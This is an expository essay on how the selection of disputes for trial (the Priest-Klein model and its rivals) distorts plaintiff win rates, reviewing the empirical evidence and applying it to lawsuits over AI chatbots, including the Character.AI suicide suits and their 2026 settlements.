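Even a dispute exactly on the standard usually settles. Each side's probability estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a trial happens only if the plaintiff's is higher by more than 0.2. The chance of that is 0.8² ÷ 2, or 32%. The chance of a trial falls to about 9% for a dispute two standard deviations from the standard, and to about 1% at three.

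Suppose the law required chatbots to direct suicidal users to help. A case would probably settle for a large sum if the chatbot never did so, and for very little if it did so repeatedly. The case most likely to reach a jury would be one in which the chatbot mentioned a crisis line once and then continued the conversation. Trials would therefore overrepresent ambiguous behavior and seldom include the clearest failures.

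The line measures legal fault, though, which may have little to do with how badly the AI model failed. ChatGPT clearly failed when it invented an embezzlement accusation against Mark Walters, but his defamation claim was weak, so the case falls well below the standard for liability.

The prediction that plaintiffs win half of trials follows from the same reasoning. The chance of a trial is highest at the standard and falls equally on both sides. As σ shrinks, only disputes in a narrow band around the standard go to trial. In a narrow enough band, about as many disputes lie just above the standard as just below it, even if one side would win the great majority of disputes overall.

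### Five hypotheses

Klerman and Lee separate five claims that readers often run together:

- *Trial selection*. The cases that go to trial are not a random sample of all disputes.
- *Fifty-percent limit*. As the two sides predict results more and more accurately, the plaintiff win rate at trial approaches 50%.
- *Fifty-percent bias*. The plaintiff win rate at trial is closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute went to trial.
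- *Asymmetric stakes*. If the defendant would lose more from a judgment than the plaintiff would gain, plaintiffs win less than half of trials. If the plaintiff has more at stake, they win more than half.
- *No inferences*. Selection is so strong that the plaintiff win rate reveals nothing about the legal standard or the people applying it.

The two fifty-percent claims apply only when both sides have the same amount at stake.

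Priest and Klein supported these claims with graphs and simulations rather than proofs. Three decades later, Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, proved the trial selection, fifty-percent limit and asymmetric stakes hypotheses under the model's assumptions. Their proofs hold for any distribution of disputes that is continuous, has no gaps and has a bounded density, so disputes need not follow a bell curve.

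The fifty-percent bias hypothesis holds when both sides predict the outcome very accurately, but otherwise it can fail. Suppose plaintiffs would win half of all disputes, but most of the cases they would win are close and most of the cases they would lose are hopeless. Close cases go to trial more often, so selection raises the plaintiffs' win rate at trial above 50%.

The no-inferences hypothesis is generally false. In *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, Klerman and Lee (2014) showed that, under a wide range of plausible conditions, a large enough change in the law in plaintiffs' favor raises their win rate at trial, even in Priest and Klein's own model. Of the five claims, the trial selection hypothesis has the best empirical support.

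### When one side has more to lose

An AI developer can have more at stake in a lawsuit than the damages. Losing a $1 million case might set a precedent, damage the developer's reputation and help other injured users to sue. If a loss would cost the defendant α times what the plaintiff would gain, the condition for a trial becomes:

Pₚ − αP_d > (C − S) / J

Some papers, including Lee and Klerman's, apply α to the plaintiff's stakes instead, so in those papers a value below 1 means the defendant has more to lose.

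The table shows what happens when the defendant's stakes double and the extra cost of a trial stays at 20% of the damages. Each cell gives the left-hand side of the condition, which must be above 0.2 for the case to go to trial.

| Plaintiff's estimate (Pₚ) | Defendant's estimate (P_d) | Equal stakes (α = 1) | Defendant's stakes doubled (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 2% | 0.29: trial | 0.27: trial |
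| 50% | 16% | 0.34: trial | 0.18: settles |
| 84% | 50% | 0.34: trial | −0.16: settles |
| 98% | 69% | 0.29: trial | −0.40: settles |

All four cases go to trial when the stakes are equal, but only the weakest does when the defendant has twice as much to lose. Doubling the defendant's stakes raises the most it will pay to settle by its estimated chance of losing times the judgment (P_d × J), so the increase is greatest when the defendant expects to lose. In a $1 million case, a developer that sees a 50% chance of losing will pay $500,000 more to avoid a trial, while one that sees a 2% chance will pay only $20,000 more. Strong claims therefore settle, and plaintiffs lose most of the weak ones that go to trial.

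AI developers may not have more at stake than the people suing them. A law firm with a hundred similar clients also cares about precedent. If the stakes doubled for both sides, neither would gain an advantage, but the gap needed for a trial would fall from 20 points to 10, so more cases would be tried. Lee and Klerman give the example of patent suits, where the plaintiff can have more to lose because a ruling that the patent is invalid would prevent suits against anyone else. A developer might also worry that paying one claimant will encourage others. That concern raises the cost of settling (S_d) and makes trials more likely in strong and weak cases alike.

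### When one side knows more

Priest and Klein treat the two sides as equally well informed. In a rival family of models, one side knows something important that the other doesn't. Bebchuk (1984), in *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information*, analyzed how this can prevent a settlement. In his model, as Daughety and Reinganum (2014) describe it in *Settlement and Trial*, the defendant knows its chance of losing, but the plaintiff has to choose a settlement demand without knowing it. Defendants with weak cases accept the demand, and those with strong cases refuse it and go to trial.

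Suppose 100 people each sue a different developer for $1 million, and a trial would cost each side $100,000. Half the developers are high-risk and would lose at trial with probability 0.8. The other half are low-risk and would lose with probability 0.2. Each developer knows which group it belongs to, but the plaintiffs know only that the groups are the same size. Each plaintiff makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand, and settling costs nothing.

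A low-risk developer expects a trial to cost it $200,000 in damages and $100,000 in legal costs, so it will pay up to $300,000. A high-risk developer will pay up to $900,000. That gives a plaintiff two sensible choices:

- *Demand $300,000*. Every developer accepts, and the plaintiff receives $300,000.
- *Demand $900,000*. A high-risk developer pays. A low-risk one refuses, and the plaintiff goes to trial and expects to gain $100,000 after costs. The average is $500,000.

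A demand between the two would collect less from the high-risk developers, and the low-risk developers would still refuse it. If plaintiffs demanded more than $900,000, every case would go to trial and they would average $400,000 per case. So the best demand is $900,000. The 50 high-risk developers pay it, the 50 low-risk developers go to trial, and plaintiffs win 10 of those trials, or 20%. They would have won 50% if all 100 cases had gone to trial.

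Changing the number of high-risk developers gives a less obvious result.

| High-risk developers out of 100 | Best demand | Trials | Plaintiff win rate at trial | Win rate if every case went to trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $300,000 | 0 | No trials | 32% |
| 30 | $900,000 | 70 | 20% | 38% |
| 50 | $900,000 | 50 | 20% | 50% |
| 90 | $900,000 | 10 | 20% | 74% |

Between the second row and the last, the number of high-risk developers triples, but trials fall from 70 to 10 and the win rate at trial stays at 20%. Someone who looked only at verdicts could conclude that the industry had become safer. The win rate is constant only because the example has two groups. With a continuous range of risks, as in Bebchuk's model, the best demand would vary, and the win rate could too.

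#### Any win rate is possible

Shavell (1996), in *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible*, used a simple model of this kind to show that the win rate has no tendency toward 50%. For instance, if the two groups of developers would lose with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, the best demand is $1 million, the second group goes to trial, and plaintiffs win 60% of trials. Other numbers give other rates. Shavell also showed that the win rate at trial does not determine how many of the settled cases plaintiffs would have won.

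The direction of the effect depends on who has the information. If plaintiffs know the strength of their cases and defendants don't, the plaintiffs with the best cases turn down settlement offers. Plaintiffs then win a larger share of trials than they would if every case went to trial.

Hylton (2000), in *An Asymmetric Information Model of Litigation*, built a fuller model in which defendants decide how careful to be, know whether they met the legal standard, and make the settlement offer. Some defendants that broke the standard try to pass as innocent by making the same low offer that innocent defendants make. Plaintiffs reject some of these low offers and go to trial. Defendants that broke the standard still settle more often than innocent ones, so plaintiffs generally win less than half of trials. The main exception is when the stakes are low and most defendants have broken the standard.

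Two of Hylton's other results are also reasons not to take verdicts at face value. If every defendant meets the standard, or none does, all the cases settle, because the plaintiff no longer has to guess which kind of defendant it faces. An absence of trials could therefore mean that every defendant met the standard or that none did. And if courts start to hold innocent defendants liable more often, plaintiffs may win a smaller share of trials, because the change can lead more guilty defendants to settle and leave a higher proportion of innocent ones at trial.

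#### A developer that holds the logs

These models fit an AI developer well in some respects. The developer has the logs, the internal test results and the complaints from other users, so it has good reason to settle before trial when those records look bad and can refuse when they look good. The trials would then consist mainly of cases in which the developer had a good defense. Plaintiffs would lose most of them, even if the developer had been at fault in most of the disputes.

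A low plaintiff win rate would fit the asymmetric-stakes explanation equally well, so it wouldn't show which explanation applies. But under either one, a run of trial victories for developers would be poor evidence that their models are safe.

The developer's information advantage over the plaintiff depends on the product. A chatbot user's family that has the transcript mainly lacks evidence of what the company knew and how often the same thing happened to others. A rejected job applicant may not have a record of what the software did, so selection based on private information should be stronger in cases about hiring software.

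Discovery should weaken the effect. Daughety and Reinganum describe a 1989 model by Sobel in which a defendant must reveal its private information if the plaintiff rejects its first offer. In that model, discovery always makes a trial less likely, and it leaves plaintiffs better off and defendants worse off. By the time a real AI case reaches trial, both sides may have read the same logs. The developer's private information would then explain early settlements better than it explains trials, and the remaining disagreements might look more like those in Priest and Klein's model. But discovery is seldom complete, so the developer probably keeps some of its advantage.

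Plaintiffs have private information too, such as a user's medical history. Klerman, Lee and Liu analyzed a model in which each side has partial, overlapping information about the case. In most versions, close cases are still the most likely to go to trial, but the win rate depends on how the two sides bargain. If the defendant makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can settle nearly all the cases it would probably lose, so plaintiffs win less than half of trials. If the plaintiff makes the offer, plaintiffs win more than half.

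#### How different the two accounts really are

Gelbach's *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate* (2016) proves that a generalized Priest-Klein model can reproduce what any other litigation model implies about what the two sides believe, how likely a trial is given those beliefs, and how often the plaintiff would actually win given those beliefs. The proof covers the private-information models, and it assumes that stakes and costs can vary from case to case. Trial rates and win rates therefore can't rule out a Priest-Klein explanation unless researchers also know something about the stakes and costs.

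Gelbach also showed that accurate predictions are not enough to produce a 50% win rate. Suppose that in 980 of 1,000 disputes, both sides correctly predict the winner. In another 10, each side is certain that it will win, and in the last 10, each is certain that it will lose. Only the 10 disputes in which both sides expect to win go to trial. The plaintiff win rate is the share of those 10 that the plaintiff wins, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. The same would be true if there were only one such dispute in a million. Priest and Klein get 50% because their model makes the plaintiff and the defendant equally likely to be the one who is wrong in disputes close to the standard.

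### How far real litigation is from the limit

Even if Priest and Klein's assumptions are right, the win rate is exactly 50% only in the limit as σ approaches zero, where the number of trials also approaches zero. Any trial that takes place is therefore some distance from the limit, and how much the win rate can differ from 50% depends on that distance.

Suppose disputes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the decision standard is one standard deviation above the average. Plaintiffs would then win 16% of cases if every dispute went to trial. With equal stakes, and the extra cost of a trial at 20% of the damages, solving the model numerically gives approximately these results:

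| Size of prediction errors (σ) | Share of disputes that settle | Plaintiff win rate at trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99% | 48% |
| 0.2 | 95% | 41% |
| 1 | 79% | 22% |

Most claims are weak, and plaintiffs would win only 16% of them if every dispute went to trial. Selection pushes the win rate at trial close to 50% when 99% of disputes settle, but the rate stays much closer to 16% when 79% settle.

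Priest and Klein thought that the top row described American litigation. Only about 1% of cases went to trial, and they inferred that the other 99% had settled. But judges ended many of those cases by dismissing them or granting summary judgment. *Settlement as Construct* (Alexander, Dahlberg and Tucker, 2024) traces the popular claim that 95% of cases settle to the same mistake.

Klerman and Lee put the US settlement rate at around two-thirds. That is about the lowest rate the model can produce with the costs in the table, because even disputes exactly on the standard settle 68% of the time. The model would produce a rate that low only if the prediction errors were much larger than those in the bottom row. Outside the United States, the settlement rate is often 20% or lower.

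The two-thirds figure is an average over very different kinds of case, and it depends on what counts as a settlement:

- Eisenberg and Lanvers (2009), in *What is the Settlement Rate and Why Should We Care?*, studied about 3,300 cases in two federal districts and estimated that 66.9% had settled. The rate was 87.2% for tort cases in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, but 27.3% for suits over violations of constitutional rights in the Northern District of Georgia.
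- Alexander and colleagues used a language model to read the docket sheets of almost 347,000 federal civil cases filed in 2016 and 2017. The parties had resolved all or part of the dispute themselves in about 57% of them.
- Helland, Klerman and colleagues (2017), in *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City*, found a settlement rate of 84% in New York state courts, among cases in which the plaintiff's lawyer worked for a share of the recovery.

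Suits over injuries from chatbots are mostly tort cases, and many of the lawyers probably work for a share of the recovery. The rates of 84% and 87% may therefore be better guides to these suits than the overall average. Those rates fall between the second and third rows of the table, where selection greatly affects the win rate but does not eliminate the difference between strong and weak claims.

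Researchers disagree about how much anyone can learn from win rates in that range. Klerman and Lee argue that a large enough shift in the law should change the win rate by an amount detectable in a reasonably sized sample. Gelbach thinks this is too optimistic. The conditions required for this inference are hard to check, and he argues that assuming they hold is little different from assuming that selection isn't a problem. The inference is even harder for AI cases because the law, the models and the developers' willingness to settle may all be changing at once.

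## What empirical tests of the Priest-Klein model found

Tried cases are hard to compare with settled ones because settled cases have no verdict. A few researchers have found ways around this, and their studies are the best evidence on selection. Most others have had to rely on verdicts alone, so their results are harder to interpret.

### Do stronger cases settle?

#### Malpractice claims

In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (2006), Studdert, Mello and colleagues had doctors read the files on 1,452 closed malpractice claims drawn at random from five US insurers. For each claim, a doctor judged whether the patient had been injured and, if so, how likely it was that a medical error had caused the injury. The researchers counted a claim as involving error if the doctor thought error more likely than not.

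The doctors found errors in 889 claims, or 63% of those involving an injury. The hospital-record studies had linked only about a fifth of claims to a negligent injury. The definitions differ, since not every error is negligent, but an insurer's file also holds more evidence about a claim than a hospital chart does. The higher figure gives some support to the view that the hospital studies overstated the number of groundless claims.

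| | Claims with an error | Claims with an injury but no error |
|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | 889 | 515 |
| Went to trial | 10% | 23% |
| Plaintiff won, if tried | 43% | 9% |
| Plaintiff received money, if resolved out of court | 77% | 34% |
| Average payment, if any | $521,560 | $313,205 |

Claims without an error were more than twice as likely to go to trial as claims with one. The percentages imply about 89 trials of claims with an error and about 118 of claims without one, so about 57% of trials involved no error, compared with 37% of all claims. Anyone who judged malpractice claims by the trials alone would wrongly conclude that most were groundless.

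The main weakness is that the doctors could see how each claim had ended. The researchers told them to ignore the outcome, but plaintiffs lost 79% of the trials, so a doctor swayed by the result would have leaned towards finding no error in the tried claims. That bias would create a gap of the same kind even if no real one existed. The doctors' judgments were also only moderately consistent. When a second doctor reviewed a tenth of the files without seeing the first review, the two agreed about errors well beyond chance (a kappa score of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement) but often disagreed about missed diagnoses.

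This pattern differs somewhat from Priest and Klein's basic model, in which close cases go to trial. The doctors described only 85 of the 515 non-error claims as close calls. Even if all 85 went to trial, the other 33 of the 118 non-error trials involved claims that the doctors thought were clearly weak. A defendant who has more at stake than the plaintiff, or who knows more about what happened, would be expected to pay strong claims and fight weak ones in this way.

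Payment followed the doctors' judgments fairly well. In 73% of claims, either the doctors found an error and the plaintiff received money, or they found no error and the plaintiff received nothing. Errors without payment (16% of all claims) were more common than payments without an error (10%). *When Tort Resolutions Are "Wrong"* (Studdert and Mello, 2007) found that both kinds of mismatch were more likely when the doctors thought a claim was a close call.

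#### Thirteenth-century prosecutions

Thirteenth-century English judges unintentionally ran something close to the ideal experiment, which left records of verdicts in both settled and litigated cases. Victims of crime or their relatives usually prosecuted the accused themselves, and they could agree to drop the case in return for money. Judges tolerated these settlements for much of the early part of the century, but from 1239 they usually sent the accused to a jury anyway. Jurors were local men whom the court expected to know the facts already, so they could give a verdict even if the prosecutor had stopped pursuing the case.

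Klerman's *The Selection of Thirteenth-Century Disputes for Litigation* found that juries declared the defendant guilty as charged in 82% of settled cases, but in only 37% of the cases that the prosecutor took to trial. The stronger cases tended to settle, as they did in the study of malpractice claims. Prosecutors also dropped some cases without settling, and juries declared the defendant innocent in 74% of those. Klerman and Lee's 2025 review reverses the 82% and 37% figures, which makes the two studies seem to disagree.

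Klerman argues that defendants had more at stake than prosecutors. In a 1247 Bedfordshire case, the jury reported that Ivo Quarel had struck a man with a hatchet and then had him jailed as a thief. Quarel had already settled with his victim, but still had to promise the king a fine of forty marks, about $40,000 in 2011 money. The victim received none of it and probably had to pay a small fine himself. Prosecutors may have valued revenge or their reputation, but not enough to keep most of them in court once judges stopped respecting settlements. The number of prosecutions then fell by two-thirds.

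Some defendants settled even though a trial could follow. The policy was new and the judges hadn't announced it, so it probably took some defendants by surprise. A settlement also still offered some protection, because judges obtained verdicts in only about 60% of the cases that prosecutors had abandoned.

Those missing verdicts are also the study's largest weakness. The full collection, Klerman's *Private Prosecutions of Crime in England, 1194-1294* (2001), covers more than 1,200 prosecutions in 14 counties, but the comparison uses only the years from 1239 to the early 1260s. Some records from those years don't show whether a case settled or what the jury thought. The gap could disappear if the missing cases were very different from the recorded ones, which Klerman considers implausible. Jurors may also have taken a settlement as a sign of guilt, which would inflate the 82%, and nothing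 in the records rules this out.

#### New York settlements

The main evidence against selection comes from New York City, where lawyers who work for a share of the recovery must tell the court how each case ended and how much the client received. Helland and colleagues obtained these normally confidential reports for 292,689 cases that closed between 2004 and 2013. The average settlement was $89,168. The average recovery in the 3,849 cases that a judge or jury decided, counting losses as zero, was $92,534.

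If defendants had been settling strong claims and fighting weak ones, settlements should have been worth noticeably more than judgments. Helland and colleagues suggest there may have been little or no selection. They also point out that two kinds of selection could have cancelled out, with defendants better informed in some cases and plaintiffs in others.

The New York results can also be reconciled with the other studies because the New York reports measure the value of a claim, which combines the chance of winning with the damages. Plaintiffs won 29% of the decided cases and received an average of $315,187 when they won. If the settled cases had an 80% chance of success and average damages of $111,000, they would also have been worth about $89,000 each. The decided cases would then have been much weaker on liability but involved larger damages, with no difference in average value. The New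 York figures are therefore of little use for studying how often defendants were at fault.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the malpractice claims show a gap even by the New York measure. The average out-of-court payment was $462,099, while the average tried claim brought about $167,000, counting losses as zero. Selection therefore seems to have been stronger among the malpractice claims than in New York's mix of injury cases. Doctors may worry more about their reputations than the typical defendant in the New York cases, but neither study tested this.

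The size of a claim can also affect whether it settles. Klerman and Lee describe a 1999 study of US tax cases by Leandra Lederman, which found that disputes over larger sums were more likely to go to trial, as the Priest-Klein model predicts. If the same is true of AI cases, trials would overrepresent claims for severe harm, even if the AI model's behavior was no worse in those cases.

Klerman and Lee conclude that tried cases differ from settled ones, and they call this Priest and Klein's most lasting contribution. That seems right given how consistent the malpractice and medieval results are, though only a handful of studies have been able to look at settled cases directly.

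### How close win rates come to 50%

Plaintiffs won 21% of the malpractice verdicts and 29% of the decided cases in New York. According to Klerman and Lee, nearly every study that tests for a 50% win rate finds a different rate. These findings don't refute Priest and Klein, who expected 50% only if both sides had the same amount at stake and could predict the result very accurately. But they are a reason not to treat 50% as the normal result of a fair process, or a different rate as a sign of bias.

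A better test compares groups of cases that go to trial at different rates. If a low trial rate means the parties predict results well, groups with few trials should have plaintiff win rates near 50%, while groups with many trials could have almost any rate. Waldfogel (1993), in *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*, made this comparison across case types and judges and found strong evidence for selection. As Klerman and Lee describe the results, win rates were very close to 50% where about 10% of cases went to trial and varied widely where trials were more common.

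Waldfogel then used the trial rates and win rates to estimate the parts of the model that can't be observed directly. The estimates implied that plaintiffs had more at stake in contract and property cases, that defendants had more at stake in tort cases, and that the results of tort cases were harder to predict.

These estimates are only as reliable as the model behind them. Gelbach's proof that a flexible enough Priest-Klein model can fit almost any combination of trial rates and win rates applies here too. Helland and colleagues show that the same is true of models in which one side has private information. The pattern Waldfogel found matches Priest and Klein's prediction, but it doesn't rule out the alternatives.

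#### Evidence from Taiwan

Almost all the early tests used American data. Chang and Hubbard (2018), in *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?*, applied similar tests to about half a million observations from Taiwan's civil courts. Taiwan is a demanding place to test the model because fewer than 25% of cases settle, far fewer litigants have lawyers than in the United States, and there is nothing like American discovery, so each side can keep more of its evidence to itself.

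Chang and Hubbard found support for the prediction that win rates approach 50% as trials become rarer. They rejected the rival prediction that private information would push win rates away from 50%. That rejection is surprising because private information should matter more in a country without broad discovery. They tentatively favor explanations based on over-optimism, in which both sides have similar information but each overestimates its own chances.

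The evidence from Taiwan counts against models in which only one side has private information, but not against models in which each side knows something the other doesn't, since those can produce results much like Priest and Klein's. So few cases settle in Taiwan as a whole that it is nowhere near the limit at which the 50% prediction applies. The support for the Priest-Klein model comes from the direction in which win rates move as trials become rarer.

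### Do the stakes matter?

If defendants have more to lose than plaintiffs, plaintiffs should win fewer trials. The malpractice and medieval cases both fit this prediction, since doctors have reputations to protect, medieval defendants faced heavy fines, and the people bringing the cases lost most of the trials. But as Klerman and Lee point out, doctors and accused criminals also know more about what they did than their accusers do. This private information would produce the same low win rates, so neither study can separate the two explanations.

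In *Explaining Deviations from the Fifty-Percent Rule* (1996), Daniel Kessler, Thomas Meites and Geoffrey Miller classified types of case by several features that might push the plaintiff win rate away from 50% and estimated the effect of each. According to Klerman and Lee, they found that the win rate was 3.8 percent lower when the defendant had more at stake. This probably means 3.8 percentage points, which would lower a 50% win rate to 46.2%. If it means 3.8% of the rate itself, the win rate would fall to 48.1%. The effect is small either way, and the evidence for it was statistically borderline, with a p-value between 5% and 10%.

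Most of the other features tested had clearer effects, including private information, disputes about the amount of damages rather than fault, and conflicts of interest between lawyers and clients.

The weak result may be due as much to measurement as to the theory. Researchers can seldom see what a particular defendant stands to lose, so they make assumptions about whole categories, such as that doctors care about their reputations. But the stakes can vary widely among malpractice defendants, and averaging over them would blur any effect. An AI developer facing its first suit over a new kind of harm probably has more to lose than one facing its fiftieth, but both suits would fall into the same category.

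Klerman and Lee describe the evidence for unequal stakes, and for both versions of the 50% prediction, as weak and at least partly negative.

### Can win rates reveal anything?

Priest and Klein doubted that win rates could reveal anything about the law or the quality of claims. Peter Siegelman and John Donohue tested this in *The Selection of Employment Discrimination Disputes for Litigation* (1995). They reasoned that people who lose their jobs in a recession have more trouble finding new ones, so more of them sue, including some with weak claims. If Priest and Klein were right, the weak claims would settle or be dropped, and plaintiffs would win the same share of trials as before. Instead, the win rate fell during recessions.

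The model from the previous section shows why a fall counts against complete selection. Take the earlier example in which plaintiffs would win 16% of cases if every dispute went to trial, and suppose that a recession brings in weaker claims, which lowers the average dispute by half a standard deviation. Solving the model numerically gives approximately these plaintiff win rates:

| | Before the recession | During the recession |
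|---|---|---|
| Very accurate predictions (σ = 0.05) | 48% | 46% |
| Fairly accurate predictions (σ = 0.2) | 41% | 36% |
| Poor predictions (σ = 1) | 22% | 12% |
| If every dispute went to trial | 16% | 7% |

The win rate hardly moves when both sides predict the result very accurately, because they settle nearly all the extra weak claims. If they predict poorly, many of those claims reach trial and plaintiffs lose them, which lowers the win rate. A clear fall in the win rate therefore suggests that real litigation is closer to the lower rows of the table, where predictions are less accurate.

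The test depends on the assumption that recessions bring in weaker claims. A recession could also change how employers negotiate or how sympathetic juries are, and either could lower the win rate. Klerman and Lee still consider the evidence strong, though they know of no other direct test. They also cite many studies in which outcomes vary with the judge's race, gender or appointing president. If selection were complete, the parties would account for the judge when deciding which cases to settle, and these differences wouldn't appear.

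Win rates can therefore provide some information about a single type of case over time, but a change in them can be hard to interpret. If plaintiffs began to lose more trials against chatbot developers, the models might have become safer, a well-publicized verdict might have attracted weaker claims, or developers might have started to settle their worst cases sooner. Siegelman and Donohue could interpret their result because the recession gave them a separate reason to expect weaker claims at particular times.

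### Forecasts of individual cases

In all these tests, researchers have to infer how uncertain a case was from what happened to it. Two recent studies instead use machine learning to forecast each case's outcome before it ends.

*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) uses 102,721 civil cases from federal and state courts in 12 US states, with 835,190 filings and orders. At each filing, a forecasting system estimated the chances of a plaintiff win, a plaintiff loss and a settlement, using only the documents available at that point and the results of earlier cases. The researchers trained it on the older 80% of cases and tested it on the rest. It was right 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always predicting a settlement. About one forecast in twenty gave a win or a loss more than a 90% chance, and at least 95% of those were correct.

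They then compared settlement rates for cases that were easier and harder to forecast. About a quarter of the most predictable cases settled, compared with more than half of those with low to intermediate uncertainty and about a third of the least predictable. The low rate among the least predictable cases fits Priest and Klein's model, since uncertainty leaves more room for the parties to disagree. But under the model, the most predictable cases should have settled easily, because the two sides should have agreed about the likely result.

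One explanation is that many predictable cases are not really contested, whereas Priest and Klein's model assumes that both sides are prepared to litigate. A defendant who is sure to lose may never respond, which lets the court enter a default judgment, and a judge may dismiss a hopeless claim.

The shape of the pattern is also partly due to how Lera and colleagues measured uncertainty, as they acknowledge. They count a case as uncertain when the forecast is spread evenly over the three outcomes, one of which is settlement. The most uncertain forecasts therefore give settlement a chance of about a third, which is close to the rate they found. Some settlements also appear in court records only as dismissals, and the researchers counted those as losses for the plaintiff, so some of the "predictable losses" may have been settlements.

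These problems affect their other findings less. Cases that lasted longer were harder to forecast from the start, and forecasts didn't become more certain as documents accumulated. Easy cases tend to end early, so selection occurs throughout a lawsuit as well as at trial. They also found that tort cases were the most predictable, whereas Waldfogel had inferred that torts were especially uncertain. The two results are compatible if most tort claims are routine and only the uncertain ones reach trial.

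#### Supreme Court cases

In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained a language model on fifteen years of US Supreme Court data and tested it on the 56 cases of the term that began in October 2024. The model predicted 82% of the results correctly. The Court reversed the lower court in 41 of the 56, so always predicting a reversal would have been right 73% of the time.

Stiglitz had good reason to use forecasts, because win rates can't distinguish evenly balanced cases from an equal mixture of sure winners and sure losers. Both could produce a 50% win rate, but only evenly balanced cases would support Priest and Klein. In this sample, the average forecast was a 65% chance of reversal. Few cases had a forecast close to 0% or 100%, which Stiglitz takes as support for the theory that parties don't litigate sure losers.

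That conclusion overstates the support for the theory. The Supreme Court chooses its own cases and prefers those it may want to reverse. Stiglitz allows for this when explaining why the average is above 50%, but it could also explain the lack of sure losers, since the Court has little reason to hear them. The parties' decisions about settlement may have had little to do with that lack.

The other reason is that forecasts can bunch in the middle because the forecaster doesn't know much. Someone who gave every case a 73% chance of reversal would be right, on average, about how often the Court reverses. But no case would look like a sure loser, even if the lawyers on both sides knew exactly who would win. Stiglitz's model uses more information than the average reversal rate, but with 56 cases it is hard to tell how much of the bunching reflects real uncertainty.

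#### Forecasts and the parties' beliefs

In the Priest-Klein model, whether a case goes to trial depends on the gap between the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning. An outside forecast of that chance doesn't measure the gap. If the forecast is 50% and both sides agree with it, they have every reason to settle. With the same forecast, they will probably go to trial if the plaintiff thinks the chance is 80% and the defendant thinks it is 20%.

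The parties also know things that the forecaster doesn't, such as what a key witness will say or what the company's unpublished tests found. But they don't always make good use of this knowledge. Lera and colleagues cite several studies in which lawyers and their clients were overconfident about their own cases. Overconfident parties can end up at trial even when an outsider could easily predict the result.

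Forecasts can still show what someone could have inferred from the public record at a given time. A researcher could make forecasts for both settled and tried cases, using the same kind of information, to see whether the tried cases had looked weaker or more uncertain to outsiders. Stiglitz proposes a version of this for appeals. Forecasts for AI lawsuits would have to rely on the few earlier cases of the same kind.

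### What carries over to AI cases

Malpractice claims are probably the closest match in these studies to suits over chatbot injuries. In both, an individual alleges serious harm, and the defendant holds much of the evidence and has a reputation to protect. If AI developers behave as the malpractice defendants did, they will settle many of the claims in which their models failed, and trials will overrepresent claims in which the models did not fail.

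In other AI cases, plaintiffs could instead win a larger share of trials than they would if every case were tried. This could happen when plaintiffs have more at stake than defendants, as Waldfogel inferred they did in property and contract cases. A copyright owner may be in a similar position if it fears that one defeat would encourage every other developer to copy its work. It would then settle its weak claims and try its strong ones.

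The size of the effect is unclear even when its direction is clear. Suppose reviewers found that the model had failed in 40% of the AI cases that went to trial. The share of failures among the cases that never reached trial would depend on which earlier study's cases AI litigation resembled.

| Strength of selection | Share of untried cases in which the model failed |
|---|---|
| No selection | 40% |
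| As in the malpractice claims | 64% |
| As in the thirteenth-century prosecutions | 84% |

These figures come from comparing odds. Among the malpractice claims, the odds that a claim involved an error were about 0.75 to 1 for tried claims and 2 to 1 for the rest, so the odds for tried claims were 0.37 times as high. A failure share of 40% means odds of 0.67 to 1, and dividing by 0.37 gives 1.8 to 1, or 64%. The medieval figure comes from the same method, but it compares litigated cases only with settled ones and leaves out those the prosecutor dropped. If plaintiffs had more at stake or knew more than defendants, the true share could also be below 40%.

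None of these studies covers AI cases, so there is no good reason to pick one row of the table over another. The correction could also differ between chatbots and hiring software, or change once developers have lost a few trials and become more willing to settle. Estimating it would require reading the files of AI cases that settled, as the malpractice researchers did for malpractice claims.

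## What settlements hide and what case files reveal

The malpractice researchers could compare settled claims with tried ones because insurers gave them the files. Outsiders see much less of a settled AI case. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over the death of a 14-year-old who had used the Character.AI chatbot app, lasted two years and ended without a finding on any disputed fact. A trial of a few weeks in a case about Tesla's Autopilot revealed far more to outsiders.

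### The Character.AI suits from filing to dismissal

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Families in Texas, Colorado and New York later brought similar suits. In the 126-page Texas complaint, *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), the plaintiffs accuse the defendants of negligence, selling a defective product and deceptive trade practices.

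In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all of Garcia's claims proceed, dismissing only her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The defendants had argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit, but the judge was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. FIRE, a free-speech group that thought the judge's analysis cursory, says in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, that federal defendants have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately.

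Discovery could have tested Garcia's allegations. For example, she alleged that Google had access to her son's data. The judge let a claim based on that allegation go forward but noted that "discovery may reveal such to be untrue". No court decided whether the allegation was true.

On January 7, 2026, the parties announced a settlement in principle of the suits in all four states (AFP, *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*, 2026). The Florida court dismissed *Garcia* but gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The filings contained no terms and no admission of liability (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). Even a law firm that claimed a share of the money said nobody had kept it informed about the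 deal (Law360, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*).

Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, traces the rest from the court dockets. The agreement was part of a "global settlement" with "numerous claimants", which a California probate court approved in July. A referee approved the individual settlements on October 11, and Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy the next day. Garcia dismissed her case with prejudice on October 15, so she can't bring the same claims again. The Texas case ended the same way on October 21, as did the other two family suits that month.

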